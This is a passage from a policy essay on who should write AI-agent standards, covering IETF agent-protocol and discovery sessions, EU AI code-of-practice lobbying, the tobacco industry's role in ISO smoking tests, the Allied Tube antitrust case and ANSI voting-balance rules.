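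In the discussion, Ted Hardie, a former chair of the Internet Architecture Board, argued that the new problem was passing context, meaning what an agent needs to know about the task so far, between parties at different companies, and that the proposal was not really about sessions. Hardie added that a charter written that way would help people from MCP and A2A see that the IETF was not trying to replace their protocols. Rosenberg, a proponent, said this framing helped. Brian Trammell liked a smaller scope but warned that "context propagation" would confuse AI researchers, to whom "context" means something else. Stephen Farrell doubted that anyone had shown how to pass complicated authorisation information safely, and suggested waiting for others to produce a working example and then deciding which gaps to fill.

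The session was a good demonstration of how the IETF is meant to work. Huawei supplied a third of the proponents, but a few people with better descriptions of the problem did more to reshape the proposal than Huawei's numbers did to protect it.

The discussion went less well on who would use the result. Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that MCP and A2A already handled sessions and context at scale and had a home at the Linux Foundation, and asked what would motivate those communities to rebuild on a new IETF layer. The replies in the minutes concern how the work might fit in with A2A, but don't give those communities a reason to move. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has an identifier that agents share when they work towards the same goal, and Trammell suggested that the IETF could define what such an identifier means.

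In the chat, Maxwell Gerber mentioned that the next version of MCP would remove sessions, and five days later it did. Rosenberg took this as evidence for the proposal, because a well-designed protocol could offer sessions that still worked across many machines. He may be right about the engineering, but the maintainers had already solved their problem by removing the feature the IETF was offering to standardise, and they had not needed the IETF's agreement to do it.

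Only 42 people were willing to implement the protocols, while 137 were willing to write or review documents about them. The chairs added the implementation question at the session and just 110 people answered it, so the gap comes partly from who was still voting. The count also did not record whose products the 42 work on. Rough consensus deliberately ignores who participants work for, even though support from two engineers whose employers ship ChatGPT and Claude would matter more to adoption than support from forty who build routers.

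Dapeng Liu of Alibaba told the room that "David (from MCP)" had proposed a change to the draft charter, which Liu took as a sign that the MCP side was willing to cooperate. He was probably right, but suggesting an edit is also an easy way to keep track of another group's plans, and it doesn't commit anyone to adopting the result.

### Agent discovery gets a working group

Two days before that session, the IETF had discussed a different problem under the name DAWN, that of how software finds out that an agent exists and how to reach it. The DAWN proposal looked weaker. The session notes, IETF (2026), show people disagreeing about almost everything, including whether the software should discover agents, tools, "workloads" or any entity at all.

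Eric Rescorla, who edited the current version of the TLS encryption standard, asked whether the group expected to answer queries such as who on the internet can translate French into English, and called discovery on that scale implausible. Rescorla thought the proposal would solve the easy part, which resembled the existing domain name system, but had no plan for the hard part. Resnick, who was in the chat, thought this depended on how much information an agent would publish about itself, and that Rescorla was right if it was only an identifier. Others complained that the draft left trust out of scope even though some of the agents people discovered would be malicious. At the end, Éric Vyncke, the area director responsible for the proposal, was unsure whether the IETF would charter anything.

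It did, within three months, after the people on the mailing list had narrowed the plan. The last stage shows that a single reasoned objection can hold up a charter at the IETF. A charter needs the approval of the steering group, a committee of senior participants. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) records that in the ballot on 31 August, three members were in favour, three had no objection, and one, Roman Danyliw, blocked the charter. It had enough support to go out for wider review, but could not do so until the group resolved Danyliw's points.

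The draft limited discovery to searches "within a local network, within an organization, or between organizations", and Danyliw asked how the last of these differed from the whole internet. The draft also committed the group only to "consider" protecting the information exchanged, and Danyliw asked whether that meant the group could ignore security. The charter that the IETF approved in October, also titled *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), addresses both points. It refers to cooperating parties that already trust one another, and it commits the group to protecting the integrity of all discovery information, though it no longer mentions confidentiality. Danyliw also objected that nobody had defined the "minimum" information an agent should publish, and defining it became one of the group's tasks.

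A frontier developer is closer to this group than to the first. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN)* lists a Google address for Wes Hardaker, one of the group's two chairs, and a personal address for the other, Adrian Farrel. This is unremarkable on equal terms, since a Google employee may chair a group just as a consultant may. But because the method relies so heavily on the chair's judgement, it matters a lot that the chair is independent of an employer. The IETF's main safeguard here is that the chair's decisions can be appealed.

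Google also has an interest in discovery outside the IETF. Its staff helped write the Agentic Resource Discovery specification, and Branscombe lists Cisco, GitHub, Nvidia, Salesforce and several others as contributors. DAWN's charter excludes searching the wider internet for agents, ranking them, and choosing between them by what they can do. These limits were sensible and probably saved the group, but they leave out the most commercially valuable part of discovery, since a company that decides which hotel agent comes up first can charge for the position.

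The status of the agent protocol proposal after July is less clear. DAWN's charter names AGENTPROTO, the proposal's short name, as an example of the working groups DAWN will coordinate with. This suggests that the IETF had formed that group by October or expected to.

### Developers who have a venue already

The July session is the best test so far of whether open participation is enough to bring in frontier developers, and the result is discouraging. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all have joined the people proposing the work, and the IETF's rules would not have put them at a disadvantage, but none of the presenters came from those companies. They had little reason to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI can change how agents connect to tools through MCP's own process at the Agentic AI Foundation, where they have board seats and the decision-makers already run the software. At the IETF they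 would first have had to persuade Huawei, Nokia and many sceptical individuals.

In another session, a protocol's creators did want to take part. On 18 November 2026, at its San Francisco meeting, the IETF held a session labelled "atp", which was not about AI agents but about Authenticated Transfer, the protocol beneath the social network Bluesky. Two of the engineers who created it, Bryan Newbold and Daniel Holmgren, presented drafts on how it stores users' data and how its links should be written, and the group went through the open issues. They had brought in a design that was already running and agreed to let other people change it. A small company trying to persuade others to build on its protocol has more to gain from the IETF's name than a company whose protocol every large competitor has already adopted, and the established company also risks losing control of the text.

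Developers do depend on the IETF for standards that their own protocols build on. MCP uses OAuth, an IETF standard, to let a user give an assistant limited access to an account. In the July session, Suresh Krishnan of Cisco expected the OAuth group to settle how to express what an agent may do on someone's behalf. Developers who want changes to OAuth have to go through the IETF or depart from a standard that their customers' security teams rely on. Equal terms are more likely to work in groups like this one, where a developer needs something that only the group can provide, and least likely to work where the standard would mainly restrict developers, as with the IETF's AI Preferences group.

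Frontier developers were mostly absent from the IETF's main agent session, so nobody has shown that rough consensus fails when they take part. But a body that treats everyone equally cannot offer special incentives to participants it especially needs, or make attendance a condition of anything.

### Who can afford to keep turning up

The most common objection to equal terms is about money. Joining an IETF mailing list is free, but influence comes from following a subject for years, and most people who can do that are paid to by their employers. Following the agent work in person from the first side meeting meant travelling to Madrid, Montreal, Shenzhen, Vienna and San Francisco in sixteen months. The next three meetings are in Kuala Lumpur, Berlin and Vancouver. This travel is an ordinary business expense for Cisco or Huawei, but it could take most of a year's travel budget at a patients'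 charity or a two-person software company.

The IETF replies that nobody has to travel to its meetings. It says most of its work takes place online, and it offers waivers of the meeting registration fee. People can speak in sessions remotely as well as write in the chat, and no decision is final until people on the mailing list have had a chance to object. The hackathon before each meeting is free and open to everyone, according to the IETF (2026), and people can join it remotely too. Taking part this way costs far less than a platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation.

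The reply works for travel, but time is a harder obstacle. The request for the July session listed seven technical drafts, and anyone who wanted to object usefully had to read at least some of them, follow the mailing list, and come back when the authors replied. A fee waiver does not reduce that work. Time also matters more under rough consensus than under voting, because a technical objection may take a week to prepare, while a vote takes a minute to cast.

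A frontier developer would not have to cheat to benefit from this. It could assign an engineer to each of the IETF's agent groups, and those engineers could attend every session, answer every message politely and change their minds when proved wrong. Rough consensus would protect anyone who voiced disagreement with them, but the chair cannot weigh an objection that nobody raises. If the small bank cannot spare anyone to read the mailing list in the month the group settles its payment rule, nobody mentions the hundred payments of $50, and the chair correctly finds rough consensus.

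## The case for keeping developers out of the decision

Even if the small bank found someone to read the mailing list, that person would be arguing with companies that earn more if the payment rule is loose. An agent that stops to ask before every purchase is slower and more irritating to use, so its developer would like it to ask less often, while the customer and the bank bear most of the cost of a fraudulent charge. Some critics of the industry argue that nobody should write a rule they would profit from weakening, and conclude that the companies should have no part in the decision.

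These critics accept that developers know the most about their own systems, but think a committee can get that knowledge without giving developers a vote. A drug company gives its trial results to the regulator and answers questions about them, but the regulator makes the decision. A committee on agent payments could likewise ask developers how often their agents buy the wrong thing, publish the answers, and let people who do not gain from a high limit set it.

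This argument is good for safety rules but weak for connection protocols, because developers want those to work. Standards bodies also lack the drug regulator's main power, which is to keep a product off the market until the company hands over its trial data. A standards body can only ask for evidence and sees what developers choose to send, so its members have to know enough to ask the right questions.

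### Bans, observers and consultation

Keeping developers out can mean several things. Under a full ban, their staff could not attend, draft or comment. As observers, they could follow the drafts and perhaps speak, but would have no vote. If they were only consulted, they would be asked for evidence and comments, but other people would write the text and decide what to use. A body can also bar someone from a single post. For example, critics of the US National Security Agency called on a cryptography group linked to the IETF to remove a co-chair who worked for the agency.

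Nobody prominent appears to argue for a full ban on AI developers in standards bodies. Web publishers did write a licensing standard for AI without them, but did not claim that every standards body should do the same. Bram Vranken, a Brussels campaigner against corporate lobbying, comes closest. During the last stage of negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Vranken argued in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that governments should restrict lobbying by large technology companies as they had restricted lobbying by tobacco companies. Such a restriction would limit the companies' contact with officials but would not remove their engineers from working groups.

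There is no obvious advocate for giving developers observer status, although Europe gives their critics something similar. EU law gives four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests the right to take part in European standards work. They receive some public funding but have no vote. National standards bodies have votes, and a company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch.

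*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Vranken's employer, Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the result in the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the AI Act. The committee does not publish its membership, so the investigators searched LinkedIn and similar sources and found 143 people who seemed to belong to it. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%, while 13 came from civil society. The sample is incomplete, since the European Commission put the membership at more than 200. But the Commission accepted that industry had a majority and defended this as normal for highly technical standards.

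A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is better evidence for excluding developers than the head count. A Microsoft employee edited both that standard and the matching European one. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international text. But 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a company sells hiring software that unfairly rejects disabled applicants. Under 42001's definition, it could weigh expected lawsuits against expected revenue, whereas under the AI Act's it has to reduce the harm to the applicants.

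The Commission agreed that 42001 did not fit the Act, and the committee went through the standard line by line. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. The dispute shows that companies will offer a text that suits them, but also that such a text can fail when a law has already fixed the aim and other committee members are ready to object.

Some experts defend consulting developers without letting them draft. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* sets out a two-track proposal for European standards by Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant. Standards bodies would keep the work on interoperability and minimum levels of health and safety. The European Commission would preside over drafting, through a more open and participatory process, where the interests of affected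 people conflict directly with the provider's or the question is politically divisive. Under this split, MCP would stay with its maintainers, and a rule on when an agent may spend money would go to the Commission.

Yeung and Shaw did not say exactly how officials would sort standards into tracks, and some agent standards would be hard to place. For example, a protocol that identifies the person behind an agent helps two systems connect, but it also affects who can track that person. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was less critical of the present arrangement. A non-governmental organisation had complained that the Commission did too little to keep the AI standards process open and accountable. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded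 that the Commission properly reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. The Ombudsman also suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent.

### How cigarette makers wrote the test for cigarettes

Vranken's comparison with tobacco fits standards especially well, because cigarette makers largely wrote the ISO tests that governments then used to regulate cigarettes.

ISO set up its tobacco committee in 1968. Much of the technical work was done by CORESTA, a research organisation that industry chemists had started in 1955. CORESTA devised methods, tested them in its members' laboratories and sent them to ISO, where the national bodies voted on them. They approved one of these, a method for measuring nicotine vapour in air, with only editorial changes.

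Internal files that American lawsuits later made public show that the companies understood the value of this route. In 1993 a researcher at Philip Morris in Europe advised a senior manager that the industry should finish the technical work inside CORESTA before asking ISO to endorse it, and estimated that industry made up about 80% of the ISO committee. Fifty-two people attended the committee's 1995 meeting in South Africa. Apart from the two who ran its secretariat, only seven said they represented a national standards body. In 1996, when government laboratories wanted a say in the method for hand-rolled cigarettes, CORESTA's scientists proposed inviting them to help validate the method after CORESTA had settled it.

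The ISO test uses a machine that takes a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute. Many filters have tiny holes around them that let in air, which dilutes the smoke. A smoker's lips and fingers cover some of the holes, and smokers who get less nicotine than they want also puff harder or more often. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a study of cigarettes on sale in Australia, compared the ISO test with a Canadian one that blocks the holes and takes 55 millilitres every 30 seconds, more than three times the ISO volume per minute.

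The choice of test mattered to the companies. When European governments planned to cap tar at 15 mg per cigarette, the Marlboro on sale there measured about 15.5 mg. Philip Morris led a three-year effort, with people from 23 markets, to harmonise the testing methods. The new ISO method put Marlboro at around 14.5 mg. Manuel Bourlas, a company manager, wrote in a 1993 memo that "no product change ever took place".

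British American Tobacco went further with a brand called Barclay, which it sold as having 1 mg of tar. Four channels in the filter let in extra air when a machine tested the cigarette, but a smoker's lips partly closed them. With the channels blocked, the figure was 5 mg. Philip Morris objected, and the two companies fought over the test at ISO meetings in Paris, Turkey and China between 1985 and 1988. By 1989 they had agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for filters like Barclay's and leave the measurements of ordinary cigarettes alone. Their rivalry had exposed the flaw that favored British American Tobacco, but both companies sold cigarettes with holes that smokers covered, so neither had a reason to correct the test for those.

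Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, objected that critics had relied on a few selective quotations from company memos to show that the industry developed the method unilaterally. This is a reasonable warning, since managers may exaggerate their influence when they write to one another. But it does not account for the Marlboro figures, and the standard machine still leaves the filter's ventilation holes open.

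Health groups could have taken part in ISO's work on the test through their national standards bodies, but few tried, so for years hardly anyone involved represented smokers. The test's early history is therefore as much a reason to include the industry's opponents as to exclude the industry.

### What governments did about the industry's test

Governments went further in the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, concluded in 2003. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco control policies from the interests of the tobacco industry. Guidelines that the treaty's members adopted in 2008 describe the conflict between the industry and public health as irreconcilable and advise officials to deal with companies only as far as regulation strictly requires. Companies still have to tell governments what is in their products, so contact is not banned entirely. Critics of AI developers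 want a similar arrangement, in which the company supplies evidence and other people decide.

WHO also developed its own methods through its Tobacco Laboratory Network (TobLabNet), a group of government, university and independent laboratories that publishes procedures for measuring nicotine, carbon monoxide and other substances in smoke. *Analysis of nicotine, tar, carbon monoxide, total particulate matter*, a study of cigarettes and bidis (thin, hand-rolled cigarettes) from India and Myanmar, used WHO procedures for nicotine and carbon monoxide. But it followed ISO standards to prepare the cigarettes and set up the smoking machine, and used a CORESTA method to measure water. This suggests that scientists outside the industry have produced methods that laboratories trust, but have not replaced everything the industry helped to write.

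Canada's government modified the ISO method without waiting for international agreement. Its version gave results for a range of smoking, from ordinary to intense, so that the figures were closer to what smokers inhale. Keeping the industry out of the decision worked there because the government could require companies to accept the result if they wanted to sell cigarettes.

The European Union kept the older test. A 2014 directive limits each cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and names the ISO methods for measuring them. In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking and 14 other bodies asked the Dutch food safety authority to take filter cigarettes off the market if they exceeded the limits when smoked as intended. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, among other things,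 whether the directive was compatible with Article 5.3.

In February 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Filter cigarettes* (2022) that Article 5.3 does not prohibit all participation by the industry and exists to stop its interests from influencing policy. The directive was therefore not invalid merely because tobacco companies had helped to set the standards at ISO. The distinction between participation and influence is hard to apply to a test that companies helped to design for their own products. The judges did not rule that the test was accurate, and they declined to consider studies that appeared after the directive was adopted.

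The foundation briefly succeeded when the Rotterdam court ruled that the ISO method did not comply with the directive, because it took too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. The Dutch authorities' side appealed, and a second set of questions went to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the court ruled that the foundation could not rely on any other method to have cigarettes withdrawn from sale, because it had been able to read the ISO standards.

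The Dutch campaign site TabakNee, in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), puts average emissions in real use at two to three times the ISO figures and notes that the Dutch public health institute has twice found that the ISO method grossly underestimates what smokers inhale. ISO itself published an intense method in 2018, with the filter's ventilation holes fully blocked, and *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* used both methods. The directive still specifies the old one. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026), changing the method is now up to the EU institutions, chiefly the Commission.

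Lawmakers could make the same mistake with AI. Keeping developers from drafting a regulation would achieve little if the regulation then cited an ISO standard that the developers' staff had written.

### Where AI differs from tobacco

Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, so a tobacco company cannot make its product safe without giving up most of its business. An AI agent is useful, and a developer whose agent empties a customer's bank account will probably lose customers. The developer's interests conflict with the public's mainly where the harm falls on someone other than the customer, or where safety makes the product slower or more expensive.

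Governments also need much less help from tobacco companies than from AI developers. The Dutch institute could buy a packet of cigarettes, tape over the filter holes and measure the smoke. An outsider can test the released version of an AI agent but cannot see how often it goes wrong across millions of users, and the developer may replace the model a few months later. A committee that excluded developers would lose information it could not easily get elsewhere unless a government forced the companies to hand it over.

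The two cases are most alike in how companies could influence a test. A developer that helped choose the scenarios in a payment test could train its agent on similar ones. The agent would then pass, much as Barclay passed the smoking-machine test, but might be no more careful in a real shop. The Barclay dispute suggests that competition between AI developers would not be enough to prevent this. A developer would object to a test that favoured a rival, but if all the large developers found real-world testing expensive, none of them would have much reason to demand it.

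### Huawei and the cost of exclusion

The United States restricted dealings with the Chinese company Huawei on national security grounds, and the restrictions also hurt American companies. On 16 May 2019, the Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which meant that companies needed a licence to supply them with many American goods and technologies (IEEE, 2019). The listing did not remove Huawei from any standards body. But explaining a technology to a foreign company's engineers can count as exporting it, so an American engineer who answered a technical question in a working group might have been breaking the law.

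IEEE, which is based in New York, reacted in the last days of May by barring Huawei's employees from reviewing and editing papers for its journals. RICentral's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reported that they could still submit papers and attend IEEE conferences, and that IEEE expected the change to have little impact. Many Chinese scientists disagreed. siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reported that the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications arm. Yicai Global's *US Science Publisher IEEE Lifts Ban on Huawei Staff Peer-Reviewing Papers* reported that the China Association for Science and Technology and ten industry associations had condemned the limits.

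IEEE lifted its restrictions on Huawei employees on 2 June, after the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees*. By imposing the restrictions for a few days out of legal caution, IEEE, which has members in more than 160 countries, had risked its standing in China.

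The US government took longer to resolve the standards problem. Within a week of the listing, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let American companies take part in 5G standards work alongside Huawei. The licence was extended to August 2020, according to WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published*. By then a June 2020 rule had replaced it, letting companies release low-level technology to Huawei and 114 affiliates without a licence if they did so to help develop a standard, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020). The department widened this permission in 2022. In July 2024 it removed certain technology and software from the export rules altogether when companies release it for standards work, and applied this to every organisation on the Entity List, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related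 activity exemptions* (2024).

The Commerce Department wanted to keep export controls, and companies' worries about complying with them, from impeding American "participation and leadership" in standards, according to the official summary in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security July 18, 2024* (2024). Washington could not remove Huawei from the international partnership that writes the 5G standards. It could only make American engineers afraid to speak in front of Huawei's. If they stayed silent or stayed away, Huawei's proposals would meet less opposition, and the standards would reflect more of Huawei's work.

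Huawei has a strong position in AI standards. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice president of the company's research arm chaired the ISO/IEC committee on AI. Huawei staff also helped propose the IETF's work on agent protocols. In February 2026 the company joined the Agentic AI Foundation, the American-led home of MCP, as a Gold member, and it now helps fund the foundation while remaining on the Entity List. The foundation probably did not need the 2024 rule to admit Huawei, because American export law generally does not restrict published open-source code.

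A government that barred Chinese developers such as Alibaba from agent standards would face the same difficulty, because the bar would cover only the bodies and companies under its control and the developers would carry on elsewhere. The Huawei case shows that excluding a company from a forum hurts the government that excludes it more when the company has other forums to go to. It does not settle whether a company should write rules that restrict its own products, because the US government was worried about security, not about Huawei weakening a standard.

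### Independent drafters and the EU code of practice

The EU came closest to consulting developers without letting them draft when it produced its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code was meant to give companies that provide such models a straightforward way to comply with their duties under the AI Act. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, rather than developers to write it. Around 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in contributing.

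Developers nevertheless had better access than other participants to the experts who chaired the drafting groups. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that the Commission invited model providers to dedicated workshops with these experts. Everyone else took part in large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves but could submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the officials should answer. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

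The investigators also compared drafts of the code. Google and Microsoft had each asked, in identical wording, for the code to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as an optional risk. The second draft required companies to assess it, and the third moved it to the optional list. The third draft also softened several duties on copyright. Companies no longer had to carry out due diligence on third-party datasets, for example, and only had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

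These changes are public, but the reason for them is less certain. The experts may have found the companies' arguments persuasive, and the campaigners who investigated relied partly on anonymous insiders. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. That denial is difficult to reconcile with the separate workshops, although access to the drafters does not prove that the drafters gave way.

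Outside drafters also need staff, who may have interests of their own. The Commission hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Kroet reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the arrangement to the Ombudsman. The two groups pointed out that Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and had received a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while the drafting was under way. Insiders said that the contractors collected questions and summarised written comments. This work may give the contractors influence, because when hundreds of organisations send in comments, the drafters may read little more than the summaries.

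Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the consultation in spring 2025 to protest industry's influence (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Other groups stayed because they expected the code to be weaker if they left. They had little bargaining power, since the Commission could finish the code without them.

Because the code was voluntary, developers could threaten not to sign it, and many officials thought it would look like a failure if the largest companies rejected it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that this gave companies a way to dilute the text. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the code was finished, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati also wrote that, near the end of drafting, a few leading American companies got bilateral meetings and exclusive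 access to the latest version. Taking away the developers' vote did not end this kind of pressure, and may have made it more important to them.

Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati, a researcher at the think tank The Future Society, thought the Commission was in a stronger position than it realized. They argued that it could adopt the code without any signatures and make it the official way of assessing whether a company complied with the Act. A company that refused to follow the code would still have to meet the Act's requirements and show that its own methods worked equally well, which would be more trouble than following the code. The Commission and the member states approved the code in August 2025, and EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025) reports that most of the large companies signed it, as the Commission had wanted.

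## The case for giving developers seats but limiting their power

Supporters of this approach want the developers' knowledge and some commitment to implement the resulting standard. To keep developers from controlling the committee, they would limit how many votes one interest may hold and require all members to disclose who pays them. A committee also has more influence over developers that hold seats, because it can make them explain their objections to the other members and take away their votes if they cheat. When the European Commission kept developers from drafting its code of practice, they instead bargained over whether they would sign it.

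American standards bodies have used limits like these for decades, and disputes over more ordinary products than AI, including plastic pipe, have tested them.

### How steel companies packed a meeting

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all conduit sold in the United States was steel, the material the National Electrical Code approved. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the code and revises it every three years. Indian Head, a manufacturer, had begun selling conduit made of PVC, a plastic it said was easier to bend and cheaper to install, and it asked the association to approve PVC too. The worry that PVC would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had some scientific basis.

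The code was voluntary, but a company would have struggled to sell conduit without its approval. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted it word for word, and private laboratories would not normally certify a product the code did not approve.

One of the association's expert panels approved the PVC proposal, which then went to the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) is the leading case on what happened next. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and its own sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. They recruited 230 people and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships, registration and attendance. Allied alone brought 155, including the wife of a sales director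 and staff from two divisions that sold no electrical products. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting, where group leaders told them where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote.

The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members at the meeting supported PVC by 390 to 164.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which turned it down because the steel companies had broken no rules, though they had got around them. Indian Head then sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no rules and had acted at least partly out of a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but found that it had still subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The trial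 judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that the association was like a legislature, which companies may lobby. An appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by seven votes to two.

### What antitrust law requires

American companies can generally lobby the government for a law that hurts their competitors without breaking antitrust law. Allied argued that it had done much the same thing, since so many states turn the code into law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body and some of its voting members stood to gain from keeping a competitor out. Competitors may set standards together only if they do so fairly. Obeying the association's rules did not protect Allied, because those rules had to include "safeguards sufficient to prevent the standard-setting process from being biased".

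The Court did not list the safeguards. It also limited its ruling to cases where a company with money at stake helps make the decision, for example by voting, in a body that includes market participants. A company that only tries to persuade an independent committee is in a safer position.

Justice Byron White, who dissented, thought the ruling would drive away the people who knew most. He argued that governments rely on private codes because the people who make and sell the products help write them. If Allied had sent one engineer to argue honestly about toxic fumes and had won, Indian Head would have lost the same sales and could have brought the same lawsuit. The majority never fully answered this. A company that argues in good faith and then votes still runs some risk, and it has to trust a jury to tell honest opposition from dishonest opposition. That is hard when motives are mixed,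 as Allied's were and as an AI developer's often would be if it opposed a rival's design on safety grounds.

Standards bodies face lawsuits too. In 1982 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, that a body can be liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers do in its name. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a body that notifies the antitrust authorities of its work pays single instead of triple damages if it loses such a case, provided its procedures meet the same five criteria that OMB uses. The Act does not protect the companies that take part.

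American law therefore does not require a standards body to cap anyone's votes, but it gives both the body and its largest members good reason to want a cap. But this protection has a gap that matters for AI. A small competitor could sue, as Indian Head did, if the large developers used a committee to shut out its agent. Customers who lost money because the developers had agreed on a weak payment rule would have a much harder case, because antitrust law protects competition and the weak rule might not harm it.

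### Interest categories and the one-third limit

Most formal American standards bodies get their safeguards from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits standards developers and approves their work as American National Standards. In the current edition of its rules, ANSI (2025) defines dominance as a position of authority or influence gained "by reason of superior leverage, strength, or representation" that keeps other views from getting a fair hearing. Because the definition covers leverage as well as number of seats, a company with one seat could in principle dominate a committee.

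The balance rule is easier to apply. Each standards body sorts its voters into interest categories, and has to consider at least producers, users and general interest as categories. Normally, no category may fill more than a third of the seats on a safety standard, or hold a majority on any other standard. A committee of 40 could therefore include up to 20 people from companies that make AI agents when writing a connection protocol, but only 13 when writing a safety rule.

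ANSI classifies consultants by who pays them to take part, and committee members must disclose outside funding that might affect their category. Voting rights cannot depend on membership of any organisation, and the cost of taking part cannot be an undue barrier. The Agentic AI Foundation sells its full votes, so it could not meet these rules in its current form.

People who think a committee has treated them unfairly can appeal to the body that runs it and then to ANSI. They can argue that the committee ignored a technical objection, but they have to prove that this harmed them. ANSI can also act without a complaint, since it audits the bodies it accredits and makes them certify every year that they follow its rules. ANSI (2026) warned these bodies that missing the 9 March deadline could put their accreditation at risk.

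These rules are less strict than they look. ANSI describes the one-third limit as the historical test for balance and can approve other definitions. A committee that lacks balance only has to seek more participants. Nobody has to test for dominance unless someone with a stake in the standard alleges it in writing. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, traced the idea of balance to antitrust law, trade law, government purchasing rules and the standards bodies' own customs. They found no generally accepted definition of balance, and sometimes dramatic differences in how the bodies apply the idea.

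The rules also cover only standards that go through ANSI. Under NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), its information technology laboratory treats the rules as the final authority when it develops an American National Standard. But NIST can also publish its own guidelines on AI agents without a balanced committee.

### How large a share can block

A balance rule can keep one interest group from passing a standard alone, but depending on the approval threshold, that group may still be able to block a standard everyone else supports.

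Suppose a committee of 40 is voting on a daily limit for what an AI agent may spend without asking its user. Four frontier developers employ 18 of the voters. The other 22 come from 16 organisations, such as banks, shops and consumer groups. The rule needs 30 votes (75%) to pass. If the developers' 18 voters oppose it, it fails even if the other 22 (55%) all vote yes.

If a proposal needs a share *t* of the votes to pass, a bloc with more than 1 − *t* can block it, because the remaining voters hold less than *t*. At a 75% threshold, a bloc needs more than 25%, so the developers' 45% is enough if they vote together.

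If the committee switches to entity voting, the four developers have four of the 20 votes, or 20%, and the other 16 organisations can pass the rule with 80%.

| How the committee limits votes | Developers' votes | Share | Can they block at 75%? | Can they block at two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, one vote per person | 18 of 40 | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| A cap of one-third on developers | 13 of 39 | 33.3% | Yes | No |
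| One vote per organisation | 4 of 20 | 20% | No | No |

The one-third cap therefore limits power much less at some bodies than at others. IEEE combines it with a 75% threshold, so a category at its cap can block any standard if all its members vote together. At a body that follows ANSI's example of a two-thirds threshold, a category at its cap falls just short of a veto. An abstention can change that, because the cap applies to seats and the threshold to votes cast. In the 39-person committee, the 26 people outside the developers' bloc can pass the rule with exactly two-thirds of the vote. If one of them abstains, the other 25 make up only 65.8% of the 38 votes cast, and the developers can block the rule.

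A minority veto can be useful because it forces the majority to negotiate, but the negotiation can fail. Electronic Design's *Whatever Happened To 802.20?* describes how an IEEE group working on ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, split between a design backed by Motorola's side and one backed by everyone else. The larger side could not reach 75% of the vote, and IEEE abandoned the project. Supporters of the more popular design then formed an alliance and published a standard outside IEEE. Frontier developers could leave even more easily because they already have the Agentic AI Foundation.

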